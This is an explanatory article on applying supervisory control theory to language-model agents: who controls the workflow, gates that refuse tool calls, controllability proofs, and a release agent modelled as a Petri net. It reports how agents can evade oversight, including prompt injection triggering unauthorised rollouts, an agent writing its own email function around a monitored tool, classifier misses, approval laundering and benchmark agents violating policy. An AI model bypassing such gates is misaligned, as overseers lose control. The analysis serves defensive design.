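# Giving Language Models Control of Workflows: What Supervisory Control and Control-Flow Theory Predict

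## Who decides the next step when a program calls a language model

Workflow control is the power to decide which step of a computer process runs next, which branch the process takes and when it stops. In ordinary software, the program has all of this control, and the machine follows steps that a programmer wrote. A program that uses a language model can keep this control and call the model only for single steps, or it can let the model choose the steps. People usually call the second kind of system an agent. Two older bodies of theory are relevant to giving a model this control. Supervisory control of discrete event systems, a branch of engineering that dates from the 1980s, studies what rules can guarantee when they can only forbid actions. Control-flow theory comes from computer security and studies how to keep a running program on the paths its author set when an attacker tries to divert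 it.

The word "agent" does not reliably indicate who decides the next step. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that the word has no standard definition, and they compared the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what the user gets but not who picks the next step. Anthropic defines them as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which means that the model picks it.

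### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first turns the input into tokens, whole numbers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens by sampling from a probability distribution, and software turns those back into text. Because of the sampling, the same input can yield different outputs. The text a model receives before it produces an output is its context. Each model has a context window, which limits the total number of tokens in the input and output.

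A language model keeps nothing between calls. For its next output to reflect that it has already read page three, the harness must put that fact back into the context. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input and carries out the instructions in its output. The Codex harness resends the whole conversation with every call, so the input keeps growing, and once it passes a threshold the harness replaces it with a shorter one. Such choices can make a large difference to performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro under one harness and 55.4% under another.

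Text alone cannot fetch a page or delete a file, so the harness offers tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The basic tool in Codex, "shell", takes a command to run and optional settings such as a working directory and a time limit. To use a tool, the model includes a tool call in its output, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to run a particular function with particular arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the function, appends the result to the context and calls the model again.

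In the agent loop, the model proposes an action, the harness executes it, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats. Codex's loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, which returns control to the user. Anthropic's loop continues as long as the model stopped to request a tool. It ends if the model stopped for any other reason, such as finishing, declining the request or reaching a length limit.

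Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers in a second loop of the same kind, which doesn't involve the developer's application. Ordinary software still executes these calls, but it belongs to Anthropic, and the developer's program is usually informed of them only after they have run.

### Eight web pages, twice

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with the small task of fetching eight web pages, summarising each, and writing a report. A programmer who keeps control of the workflow would write something like this.

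```
summaries = []
for address in eight_addresses:
    page = fetch(address)
    summaries.append(model("Summarise this page.", page))
save(model("Write a report from these summaries.", summaries))
```

The program calls the model nine times. Each of the first eight calls contains one page and nothing about the others. The model's summaries, even poor ones, cannot change which page comes next.

Now suppose the programmer gives the task to the model, and the harness provides two tools, one that fetches a page and one that saves a text. The program is then reduced to the agent loop.

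```
context = [task, tool_descriptions]
while True:
    output = model(context)
    context.append(output)
    if not output.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in output.tool_calls:
        context.append(run(call))
```

The harness contains neither the number eight nor the word "summarise". Both have moved into the task description, which the model reads as text. The same few lines of code would work equally well for booking a flight, which is much of the appeal. Qi and colleagues concede that a single prompt can replace pages of orchestration code.

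| Decision | Loop in code | Loop run by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Program, from its list of addresses | Model, one step at a time |
| Branches | Program, wherever the programmer wrote an "if" | Model, for example whether to summarise now or fetch more first |
| Arguments | Program passes each address; the model supplies only prose | Model writes the address, and the text to save, into the tool call |
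| Retries | Program, if the programmer wrote a rule for failed fetches | Model reads the error and picks what to do; the harness may also retry by itself |
| Stopping | Program, when the list runs out | Model, by answering without a tool call; the harness too, if it has a limit |

Qi and colleagues list what can go wrong in the right-hand column: the model fetches the first page again, skips the fifth, or stops too soon. Their drawing doesn't show how often these failures occur, and a current model may well get through eight pages without one, but their argument doesn't depend on the frequency. The programming language guarantees that a "for" loop written to run eight times will do so. When the model runs the loop, the number of fetches depends on what it samples at each turn, so eight is not guaranteed. They conclude that looping and branching belong in code, and that a better model makes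 errors rarer without providing that guarantee.

The context also differs. When the model reaches the eighth page, its context holds the seven earlier pages and everything it wrote about them, unless the harness has trimmed it. The model chooses its next step based on this same context, including the text of those pages.

The loop in code cannot handle a situation its author did not foresee. Suppose the fourth page has moved, and the old address now shows only a notice with a link to the new one. The program will summarise the notice instead of the page. A model that runs the loop can read the notice and follow the link without a rule written for that case. Qi and colleagues accept a version of this point. They restrict their claim to tasks whose structure somebody knows in advance, and leave open-ended research to the model. How the two arrangements compare in measured trials depends a lot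 on the task.

### Degrees of delegated control

Real systems often fall between those two programs, and the terms for describing this range are new. In 2024 Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley wrote about "compound AI systems". *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines these as systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components. Both versions of the eight-page task would fit that definition, so it does not distinguish systems by who decides the next step.

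Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) separates workflows from agents in the same place as the eight-page example. It calls a system a workflow if prewritten code paths orchestrate the models and tools, and an agent if the model directs the process. The programmer Simon Willison praised the two writers, in a note of the same title, for giving a clear definition and keeping to it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, February 2025) presents a five-level scale adapted from 2024 work by Roucher and colleagues. For each level, it gives a line of sample code and states who is in control.

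The fixed pipeline is at the bottom, where the model's output has no effect on what runs next. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, built such a system at Alibaba. An expert writes the procedure as source code, and the model handles bounded jobs inside it. Their running example is a Java program that runs out of memory. The code checks how full one region of memory is and, if the figure exceeds 0.9, takes the branch for a full region. The model interprets the diagnostic data and explains the fault, but has no part in that check.

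At the next level, the model acts as a router. Mitchell and colleagues' sample code is an "if" statement that takes path A if the model gives one answer and path B otherwise. Anthropic's example is a customer-service system that sorts messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and sends each kind to its own procedure. A wrong answer sends the customer to the wrong procedure, but still one that a programmer wrote.

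Routing can become agency without any obvious break. If the model chooses the next stage after every stage and "finished" is one of the permitted answers, it controls both the order of steps and when to stop, although the program still fixes the options. Schluntz and Zhang's Anthropic essay describes a borderline case in which a central model splits up the task and hands the parts to other models. They class this as a workflow, although nobody knows the parts until the run is under way. The division into workflows and agents is therefore useful but rough, and it is usually more informative to check who controls each item in the table above.

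The next arrangement is the bounded loop, in which the model chooses tools and arguments turn by turn, but the program can refuse a choice or stop the loop. In the loop that Qi and colleagues describe for searching code for security problems, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model chooses each step. Schluntz and Zhang write that such limits are common and are meant to maintain control. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's toolkit for developers also leaves control of tools, permissions and cost limits to the surrounding program. A step limit guarantees that the eight-page run will end, but not that it will have produced a report by then.

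At the far end is unbounded autonomy, in which the model chooses every step and nothing outside it can refuse a step or end the run. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build "fully autonomous" agents, because risks to people grow with the control a user gives up. They define such agents slightly differently, by the ability to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints, and the top row of their scale mentions only the writing and executing. By that row alone, a coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test machine, with a step limit and a person who can switch it off, would count as fully autonomous, even though the limit and the person can each end the run.

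*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) shows why code execution matters. If an organisation monitors the tool its agent uses to send email, an agent that can write code may write its own function for sending email, and no email then passes through the monitored tool. The programmer no longer determines which steps are possible.

These degrees don't measure how capable the model is, since a developer can put the strongest available model in a fixed pipeline or let a weak one control the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and grades it by the user's role, from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

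### Events, plants and supervisors

The term "supervisory control" has two classical meanings. In Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), it means a person overseeing a semiautonomous machine, in their case a remotely controlled undersea vehicle. In Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, it means a mathematical theory of systems that change through abrupt events at irregular moments, as a computer's operating system does, and of how to construct rules that keep such systems within bounds. Both meanings apply to agents, since a harness can apply rules to tool calls and a person can watch the run and step in. The vocabulary below comes from the mathematical theory.

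An event is one step in a run, such as a tool call, a tool result or a human decision. The plant is the system to be controlled, described by all the sequences of events it could produce if nothing were forbidden. A supervisor is a rule that determines which events may come next after each history of events.

In the eight-page example, the plant is the model together with its tools and the web. Its possible sequences include the one the user hoped for, but also one that fetches the first page forty times and one that saves a report after three pages. In a harness, the natural place for a supervisor is the gate, which admits or refuses each proposed tool call. It is important that the supervisor's decisions depend on history. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Either step may be harmless alone, so a rule that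 looks at one call at a time cannot distinguish the leak from ordinary work.

These terms also clear up an apparent disagreement about who controls an agent. In Anthropic's definition, the model keeps control of how it does the task, whereas Zhang and colleagues call the harness the controller and the model a random policy that the harness governs. Both describe the same loop, in which the model generates proposals and the harness determines what the model reads and which proposals take effect.

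A supervisor in this theory can forbid some events but cannot force any, and it cannot forbid others, such as a web server's failure to answer. For example, a gate can block saving the report until the run contains eight summaries, but it cannot make the model request page five. The "for" loop could ensure that page five was requested because the program made the request itself. A harness can also fetch page five itself, but it then takes back control of that part of the workflow.

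## What theory guarantees when a supervisor can only forbid events

A gate that can refuse a tool call but cannot make the model request page five can still guarantee a good deal, and engineers have known its exact limits since the 1980s. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied when a supervisor can keep a process within a given set of legal runs, even if nobody can predict the next event. The answer depends on which events the supervisor can refuse, and is simple enough to work out by hand for a small agent.

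### Which behaviours a supervisor can enforce

A run of the plant is a string of events in order, and L is the set of all strings the plant could produce if no supervisor interfered. Every beginning of a string in L is also in L, because a run must go through its first nine events to reach its tenth. Mathematicians call a set of strings a language, and a language with this property prefix-closed. In one example from Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, L contains the strings in which, at every point, one machine has taken no more parts out of a buffer than other machines have put in. If we replace parts taken with deployments and parts put in with approvals, the same language describes an agent that may deploy software once per approval.

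A supervisor can forbid controllable events at any time, but it cannot forbid uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down or a network losing a packet. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) divides the events of a language-model agent in this way. The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable because a gate can refuse them. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable.

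A supervisor must always permit every uncontrollable event, no matter which events have already occurred. Each run of the supervised system starts as the empty string and grows one event at a time, and each event must be both possible in the plant and permitted by the supervisor.

Now suppose a designer writes down a nonempty, prefix-closed set K of strings from L, containing exactly the runs that are acceptable. Ramadge and Wonham's condition for enforcing K is controllability:

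*If w is in K, u is an uncontrollable event and wu is in L, then wu is in K.*

In other words, if an uncontrollable event u can follow a permitted history w, the longer history wu must be permitted too. They proved that a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly K if and only if K meets this condition. A supervisor that holds the plant to K cannot stop u after w, so wu can occur and K must contain it. Conversely, if K meets the condition, the designer can build a supervisor that, after each history w, permits all the uncontrollable events and only those controllable events that lead to another string in K. The run starts in K, and every event that can occur keeps it there.

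Suppose an agent can place an order, which the supplier then either ships or cancels. The gate can block the order but not the supplier's response. A user who wants no cancelled orders would accept three runs: the empty run, "order", and "order, ship". No gate can enforce this set, because a gate that allows "order" cannot prevent "order, cancel". The gate can guarantee that there are no cancelled orders only by blocking every order.

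### The least restrictive safe supervisor

Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) point out in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* that a supervisor can often satisfy its specification trivially, by disabling every controllable event. Never ordering is a special case of this solution. Theorists therefore look for the supervisor that permits as much as safety allows.

In the basic theory, K always has exactly one largest enforceable part, because the union of enforceable sets is also enforceable. Suppose two sets of runs both meet the controllability condition, and take any history in either set. An uncontrollable event after that history leads to another history in the same set, and so to one in the union. The union of all the enforceable parts of K is therefore the largest enforceable part. Ramadge and Wonham call it the supremal controllable sublanguage of K, and the supervisor that produces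 it is maximally permissive. If this supervisor refuses an event after some history, every other safe supervisor that allows that history must refuse the event too. A stricter gate can still cost less to run if the model submits another request after every refusal. Ramadge and Wonham mention that uniqueness fails in some versions of the theory that allow for communication delays or simultaneous events.

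Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to compute this largest set. For a prefix-closed K, the procedure starts with K and removes every history from which an uncontrollable event leads outside K, along with all its continuations. An uncontrollable event may then lead from a remaining history to a removed one, so the procedure repeats the step on the remaining set until it reaches a fixed point, a set that another round would leave unchanged. If the plant has m states and the specification has n, this takes at most mn rounds.

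The drawback is how quickly the number of states grows. Wonham and colleagues count about ten million states in a combined plant of ten machines with five states each, and each additional five-state machine multiplies that number by five. Engineers have partly dealt with this by splitting the supervisor into smaller ones. In a factory example from Ramadge and Wonham's survey, with three machines and a buffer, a single supervisor for all the rules has 96 states and 302 transitions, while a few small supervisors, each enforcing one rule, have the same effect.

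Ray (2026) proved in *What Can Be Enforced?* that if a rule language has two unlimited counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every set of rules whether it ever forbids anything. An algorithm can decide this for a simpler fragment of the language, which still covers spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

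### Keeping the finish within reach

Safety alone is a poor specification because a gate that refuses everything satisfies it. Ramadge and Wonham therefore mark some of the plant's strings as completed tasks, and call a supervised system nonblocking if every permitted run can be extended to a completed one. A counterpart of their theorem guarantees that a nonblocking supervisor can produce exactly a chosen set of completed tasks if the beginnings of those tasks meet the controllability condition and the set includes every completed task that is the beginning of a longer one in the set.

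Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate one-way doors for each animal. The supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never meet, and it must always be possible for both to return to the rooms they started in. The maximally permissive supervisor needs only two states. At first, either animal may leave its room. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return.

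A guarantee that a run can finish is weaker than a guarantee that it will. Ray gives the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. No gate can enforce this rule without interfering with runs that obey it, because the gate has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation is due. Allowing the payment can't be undone if no confirmation follows, and blocking it also stops an agent that would have confirmed. A nonblocking supervisor can ensure that confirmation remains possible after every payment, but someone else has to confirm.

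Rules that each let an agent finish its task can block it when combined, so checking each rule separately is not enough. Suppose one rule forbids issuing a refund before the customer is emailed about it, and another forbids emailing the customer before the refund is issued. The agent can complete its task under either rule alone, but under both it can neither send the email nor issue the refund. Ramadge and Wonham proved that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking in combination exactly when the completed tasks they allow do not conflict, meaning that any partial run both permit can continue to a completion both permit.

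This kind of failure occurs in practice. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate written company policies into rules for a gate. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked all tools until the user was authenticated. Because the block included the two lookup tools that authenticate the user, no conversation could recover from it. Another rule required the user's confirmation before any of eight tools that only read information, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status. Yu and colleagues' compiler looks for such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools before the gate goes into service. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. These checks catch the crudest cases of blocking, but they don't compute a maximally permissive supervisor.

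### The language model as plant and as supervisor

In an agent with a gate made of ordinary code, the language model is part of the plant, as in the eight-page example. This is convenient because L lists what the plant could do without describing how it chooses. Wonham and colleagues allow the choice to come from chance or any other mechanism the analyst has not modeled.

A language model that samples its output at random is a plant of this sort, as is one that has misunderstood its task or one under prompt injection, where an attacker has placed text in the material the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. If the supervisor is safe for L, it is safe for all three. Randomness therefore doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, though it greatly affects how often the gate has to refuse.

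The supervisor is still safe if L includes runs that the real model would never produce, though it may be stricter than necessary. The guarantee does not cover runs that the model can produce but L leaves out, so it is prudent to assume that the model may propose any available call at any moment. This assumption is riskier for completion, because the system may be nonblocking only through a path to the end that includes a call the model never makes.

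Ray reaches the same conclusion about safety for tool-using agents. The gate in this analysis can refuse every action, so the controllability condition always holds, and enforcement depends on what the gate can recognise. Ray proved that a gate with exact tests can keep every possible stream of proposals within a policy, without altering any compliant stream, under two conditions: every violation must become detectable at a definite point in the run, and the gate must have enough memory to distinguish violating histories from the others.

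If a language model decides which events to permit, it acts as the supervisor, and the theorem applies only if the model never permits an event that leads out of K. A model that misses 1% of violations does not meet this condition. By Ray's formula for independent decisions, it has about a 63% chance of letting through at least one of a hundred violating proposals.

The designer can lower the miss rate by making the judge stricter, but the judge will then block more legitimate actions. Ray shows that for any given miss rate, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions that no rule using the same information can beat. In one of Ray's tests, a judge calibrated to miss at most a tenth of the violations blocked about 78% of the harmless requests. That figure is partly due to the small number of violations, 35, available for calibration and testing, and a larger sample might allow a less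 strict threshold.

Some rules still need a judge. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies: never send personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list, never transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, and send nothing after the user revokes access. Code can add up transfers and check for a revocation exactly. But a judge has to interpret an email to decide whether it contains personal information, so the guarantee for that policy is only as reliable as the judge's decision.

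A model judge that can only add refusals cannot weaken the safety guarantee of a code gate. Ramadge and Wonham showed that when two supervisors act together and every event needs permission from both, the system can produce only the runs that each would have allowed. The code gate's guarantee therefore holds even if the judge is careless or hostile, although such a judge may block the task. The guarantee fails if the judge can override the code's refusals, and there is no such guarantee if the judge's approval is the only requirement.

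Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user by default to approve commands and file changes, which makes a person the supervisor. In auto mode, according to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a separate classifier model reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches the user's request. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the classifier is not given tool results, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot manipulate it through them. The classifier therefore has only part of the history, and it can still allow a risky action or block a harmless one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode has since become the default on several subscription plans.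 Most users will probably be safer with auto mode than with approval prompts they have stopped reading, but the supervisory theorem does not apply to it.

Claude Code also has a setting that disables all permission prompts and lets the model act freely, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. This setting corresponds to a supervisor that permits every event after every history. The supervised system is then L itself, unless a sandbox or some other barrier outside the model removes part of it. Unbounded autonomy has no such barrier, so the theory predicts that every bad sequence the plant can produce remains possible, and whether one occurs depends entirely on what the model chooses.

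The theory doesn't predict how often that will be, but customer-service benchmarks give some idea. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that in the simulated companies of τ²-bench, some tools carry out any well-formed request, and the company's policy exists only as a document that the model is told to follow. If the model cancels a reservation that the policy protects, the cancellation succeeds. On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found that an agent with a 26-billion-parameter model and no gate broke the policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed anything, or 36.8% if one confirmation from the customer may cover a batch of changes. A stronger model might well produce far fewer bad sequences, but they would still be in L.

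### A release that completes by itself

Gu and Zhu's main example shows how a supervisor can run out of options even though every tool call passes through its gate. An agent preparing a software release plans a patch, and then tests and a security scan run in either order. If the results are judged acceptable, the agent requests a human review, and after approval it may start the rollout, which puts the new software into production. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and a later event, the thaw, lifts the freeze. The forbidden outcome is a release that goes live during a freeze.

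They describe the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks sit in places and each event takes marks from some places and puts marks in others. An approval is a mark that starting a rollout uses up, so the agent cannot reuse it as it could a simple flag reading "approved". The state of the run is the arrangement of the marks at a given moment.

In the one-phase design, a rollout that has started goes live as soon as the deployment infrastructure finishes. The gate can refuse the tool call that starts a rollout, but completion needs no action from the agent, so the gate cannot prevent it. Completion is therefore uncontrollable, like the incident and the thaw. Another tool discards a rollout that is still in progress when a freeze begins.

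There are 30 states, because each of fifteen stages can occur with a freeze on or off. Nine stages come before any approval: the request has arrived, the patch is planned, both checks are pending, only the tests are done, only the scan is done, both checks are done, the results await judgment, the results have passed, and the patch awaits review. The other six stages are an approved patch, a rollout in progress, a live release, a release that went live during a freeze, a task that ended in a failed judgment or a rejection, and a rollout that the agent discarded.

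The computation first removes the two forbidden states, in which the release went live during a freeze and the freeze is either still on or over. This leaves 28 states. It then repeatedly removes any state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. The state with a rollout in flight during a freeze is removed because the rollout can complete, which leaves 27. The state with a rollout in flight and no freeze is removed next because an incident can occur at any moment, which leaves 26. An approved patch is still safe because it can become a rollout in flight only through the start, which the gate can refuse. The removals stop here, and every safe supervisor must refuse every start.

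The tool for discarding a rollout does not help, because the gate can permit the agent to call it but cannot make the agent do so, and cannot make the infrastructure wait until it does. A harness that discarded the rollout by itself would have to act before the rollout completed every time, and a system with such a harness would be a different plant.

The supervisor forbids all releases because the theory requires a guarantee that the forbidden outcome cannot occur, and nobody can guarantee that once a rollout has started. This may seem extreme, since the theory ignores how unlikely the outcome is. At the rates Gu and Zhu assume when they study the downsides of refusals, an incident would arrive before the rollout completed in only about 2% of cases.

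The requirement that every run can finish removes more states. When starts are forbidden, a run with an approved patch cannot finish, so the two approved states are removed and 24 remain. If the supervisor can forbid the reviewer's approval, it does, and a run can then end only with a failed judgment or a rejection. This system is safe and nonblocking by definition, but it is useless because no patch can be approved.

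But an approval is a human decision, which a gate can't really refuse. If approvals count as uncontrollable, states where a patch awaits review must be removed, because the reviewer might approve it. States where results have passed judgment must also be removed, because they can lead only to a review. If the judgment is uncontrollable too, states where results await judgment must be removed as well, because the results might pass. The removals continue back through the checks and the plan to the original request. Six states are left, all of them ends of runs. The starting state is not among them, so no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking.

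Gu and Zhu fix this by splitting the rollout in two. When the infrastructure finishes, the release is only staged, and a separate tool call publishes it. The extra stage brings the number of states to 32. Two of these are forbidden, and the workflow can reach them only by publishing during a freeze. The gate can refuse that call, so 30 states remain and the agent can deploy. The maximally permissive supervisor for this design refuses nothing else that the workflow allows, and it remains safe and nonblocking when the judgment and the review are uncontrollable.

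Gu and Zhu computed five configurations. All of them leave the judgment and the review within the supervisor's power.

| Design | Can the gate refuse completion? | Reachable states | Safe states | Safe states that can finish | States reached under supervision | Deploys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, no discarding, no thaw | Yes | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | No |
| One phase, discarding, no thaw | Yes | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | No |
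| One phase, discarding and thaw | Yes | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | Yes |
| One phase, discarding and thaw | No | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | No |
| Two phases, discarding and thaw | No | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Yes |

The designs without a thaw fail for a different reason from the one worked out above. If a permanent freeze begins before an approval can be acted on, the approval is safe but useless. Since an incident may follow any approval, the supervisor forbids all approvals. Even the two-phase design depends on the thaw. A staged release can finish because somebody may lift the freeze, but if nobody does, it waits forever without violating any requirement.

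The table lists the one-phase design with discarding and a thaw twice, with 30 states each time. The two rows differ only in whether completion is controllable. A designer who wrongly lists completion among the events a gate can refuse will get a supervisor that deploys and a proof that it is safe, but the proof will hold only for a system in which the gate can refuse completion. Safety in the model implies safety in the running system only if several assumptions hold, including that the gate can actually stop every event listed as controllable.

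Gu and Zhu also simulated an attack on the release agent, with 10,000 runs at each setting. A script played the agent, and in up to half of its turns an injected instruction made it request the rollout before any approval. With the gate in place, no unauthorised rollout occurred at any injection rate. A classifier that missed 10% or 30% of the injected requests reduced unauthorised rollouts but did not eliminate them. Even without injections, about 15% of runs with the classifier ended in an unauthorised rollout, because the script sometimes asked too early by mistake and the classifier looked only for attacks. The gate's result follows from its construction, since a rollout cannot start without an approval mark and none was available. The simulation is therefore better read as an illustration of the theorem than as evidence about language models.

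### The last step a gate can refuse

The calculation for the release agent works for any rule that forbids an outcome. It traces the run backwards from the forbidden outcome, through uncontrollable events, until it reaches a controllable one. That event is the last chance to prevent the outcome, so the supervisor has to refuse it. If the trace reaches the beginning of the run without finding a controllable event, no supervisor can enforce the rule.

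The theory therefore predicts that, whichever model an agent uses, a designer can rule out an outcome only if the supervisor can refuse some step before the outcome becomes unavoidable. If that step comes very early, the supervisor has to forbid a lot of harmless activity along with the harm, as it did with the rollouts. A better model or gate won't change this. The designer has to change the plant so that a refusable step comes later.

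For example, if an agent's email tool sends a message as soon as the agent calls it, the gate can only block the message at the time of the call, before any later objections are known. If the tool instead saves a draft and a second call sends it, the gate can allow all drafts and block the second call if something has changed in the meantime. Payments that an agent first prepares and then releases work the same way. Both designs add a step and usually some delay.

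Tools that do many things in a single call move the last refusable step earlier, which weakens the supervisor's control. Suppose an agent asks to run a script that copies a database, deletes the original and then informs the customers. If the gate checks only the request to run the script, everything after the start is uncontrollable, just like the rollout. The gate must either allow or refuse the whole script. With separate tools for copying, deleting and informing, it could stop the deletion if the copy had failed.

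Web searches that run on Anthropic's servers raise the same problem, since the developer's gate cannot block a particular search. The last step it can block is offering the model the search tool. To enforce a rule such as "never search for a customer's name", the developer would have to withhold the tool altogether, unless the provider enforces the rule.

The choice of what to forbid affects how much the agent can still do. A designer worried about prompt injection could guarantee that the model never reads hostile instructions only by barring it from all pages written by strangers, because the gate can refuse a request for a page but can't control what the page contains. A rule that the agent must not send private data outside the company after reading such a page is much less restrictive, because sending is a separate tool call that the gate can still refuse.

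## What the guarantee requires of the running system

The proof that the two-phase release agent never publishes during a freeze is about a Petri net with 32 states. The running system also contains files, passwords, network connections and a language model, and has too many states to list. Gu and Zhu therefore prove a second theorem, which extends safety from the net to the running system if four assumptions hold. All four are about the software around the language model and the people who configure that software.

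### Four assumptions

The gate records the run's state as the arrangement of marks in the net. The table lists the assumptions and gives an example of what can happen if only one fails. Complete mediation has two parts, one for actions and one for events.

| Assumption | What it requires | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct initial state | The record describes the real system when the run starts | The record starts with an approval that no human gave |
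| Faithful step tracking | Each admitted call and each outside event changes the record as it changes the system | The gate treats a call that deletes the production database as a call on the test copy |
| Forbidden states that cover the real hazards | If the record is not in a forbidden state, the system really is safe | The designer never listed leaked credentials as forbidden |
| Complete mediation of actions | Every consequential action passes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
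| Complete mediation of events | Every relevant outside event reaches the gate | An incident freezes releases, but the gate never learns of it and admits a release |

The proof follows the run one step at a time. The record matches the system at the start. Complete mediation ensures that every later step is a call the gate admitted, an outside event the gate recorded, or an internal step, such as drafting text, that the record can ignore. Faithful tracking keeps the record and the system matched after each step. The supervisor keeps the record out of the forbidden states, and because those states cover the real hazards, the system stays safe.

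Designers have to get the initial state and the list of hazards right when they write the net, and they cannot use a theorem to find out whether they have forgotten a hazard. For actions, Gu and Zhu rely on a sandbox and a credential broker, a trusted program that alone holds the passwords the tools need. If an agent writes its own function for sending email, that function cannot log in to the mail server.

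Faithful tracking depends on the interface that translates the model's text into an event in the net, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error. The translation is easy for a tool with a fixed name and two arguments, but much harder for a shell command, because the same line may delete the test database or the production one depending on a setting elsewhere on the machine.

Faithful tracking also requires the gate to handle proposals and events one at a time, even if several agents make proposals at once. An admitted action must take effect together with the change in the record, with no outside event in between. Suppose the gate checks for a freeze, finds none and passes on a call to publish. If a freeze begins just before publication, the assumption fails, even though the gate's decision was correct according to its record.

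A sandbox cannot ensure that events reach the gate. Tool results reach it automatically because the harness executes the calls, and a designer can arrange that human approvals take effect only through the gate. But someone else has to report an incident or a finished rollout. If the gate receives an event that is impossible according to the net, it stops admitting calls and alerts a human. This safeguard does not catch an incident reported late, because the net allows an incident at any time. Gu and Zhu therefore suggest that the gate query the source of freezes before it admits a release.

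### Harmful arguments in permitted calls

Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which consequential actions occur, in what order and how often. Gu and Zhu's gate admits a call if the interface matches it to a known event, a validator accepts its contents, the net allows the event in the current state, and the supervisor permits it. Gu and Zhu cover the net and the supervisor in their proofs but leave the validator to others. The validator might, for example, compare a recipient with an approved list.

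An injected request that passes all four checks goes through, whatever its purpose. A permitted deployment can carry a patch with a backdoor, and a permitted email can carry a password to a recipient the attacker chose. A designer can use the net to prevent a credential leak only where the leak would need an action that the workflow does not allow at that point. Human review has the same weakness, because an attacker can produce a malicious patch that a reviewer approves. Gu and Zhu call this approval laundering. The gate limits what a hijacked model can do next, but it does not prevent the hijacking.

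### Approvals that are spent

Under a rule such as "deploy only after approval", a net can either consume the approval when a deployment starts or only check that it exists. The release agent's net consumes it. If the net only checks for the approval, the mark stays in place, and one approval permits any number of deployments. An attacker who gets the agent to repeat an approved deployment then needs no new approval.

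The guarantee for spent approvals is simple arithmetic. Each approval adds one mark and each execution removes one, so the number of marks left is the number at the start, plus approvals, minus executions. A place in a Petri net cannot hold fewer than zero marks. Therefore, at every point in every run:

*executions ≤ approvals + marks at the start*

If the run starts with no marks, executions never exceed approvals. This follows from the structure of the net, so it holds for any number of approvals and doesn't need to be checked by searching the net's states.

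No finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can express this rule for every number of approvals. Suppose an automaton with N states could. There are N + 1 possible histories with between 0 and N approvals and no executions, so two of them must end in the same state. Call their numbers of approvals m and n, with m smaller than n. Because the state is the same, the automaton must allow the same executions after both histories. But n executions are legal after n approvals and illegal after m, so the automaton either blocks a legal sequence or allows an illegal one.

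An automaton is enough to count unspent approvals if someone limits their number in advance. If the limit is five, it needs six states, one for each count from zero to five. An "approved" flag has only two states, so it cannot distinguish one approval from twenty.

Gu and Zhu use the same construction for budgets, with one mark for each unit. It works directly as long as the supervisor can refuse every event that uses up a mark. A condition that an uncontrollable event can make false, such as no freeze being in effect, needs the backward calculation from the forbidden states. A budget can also run out before the task is finished, so counting alone does not make a system nonblocking.

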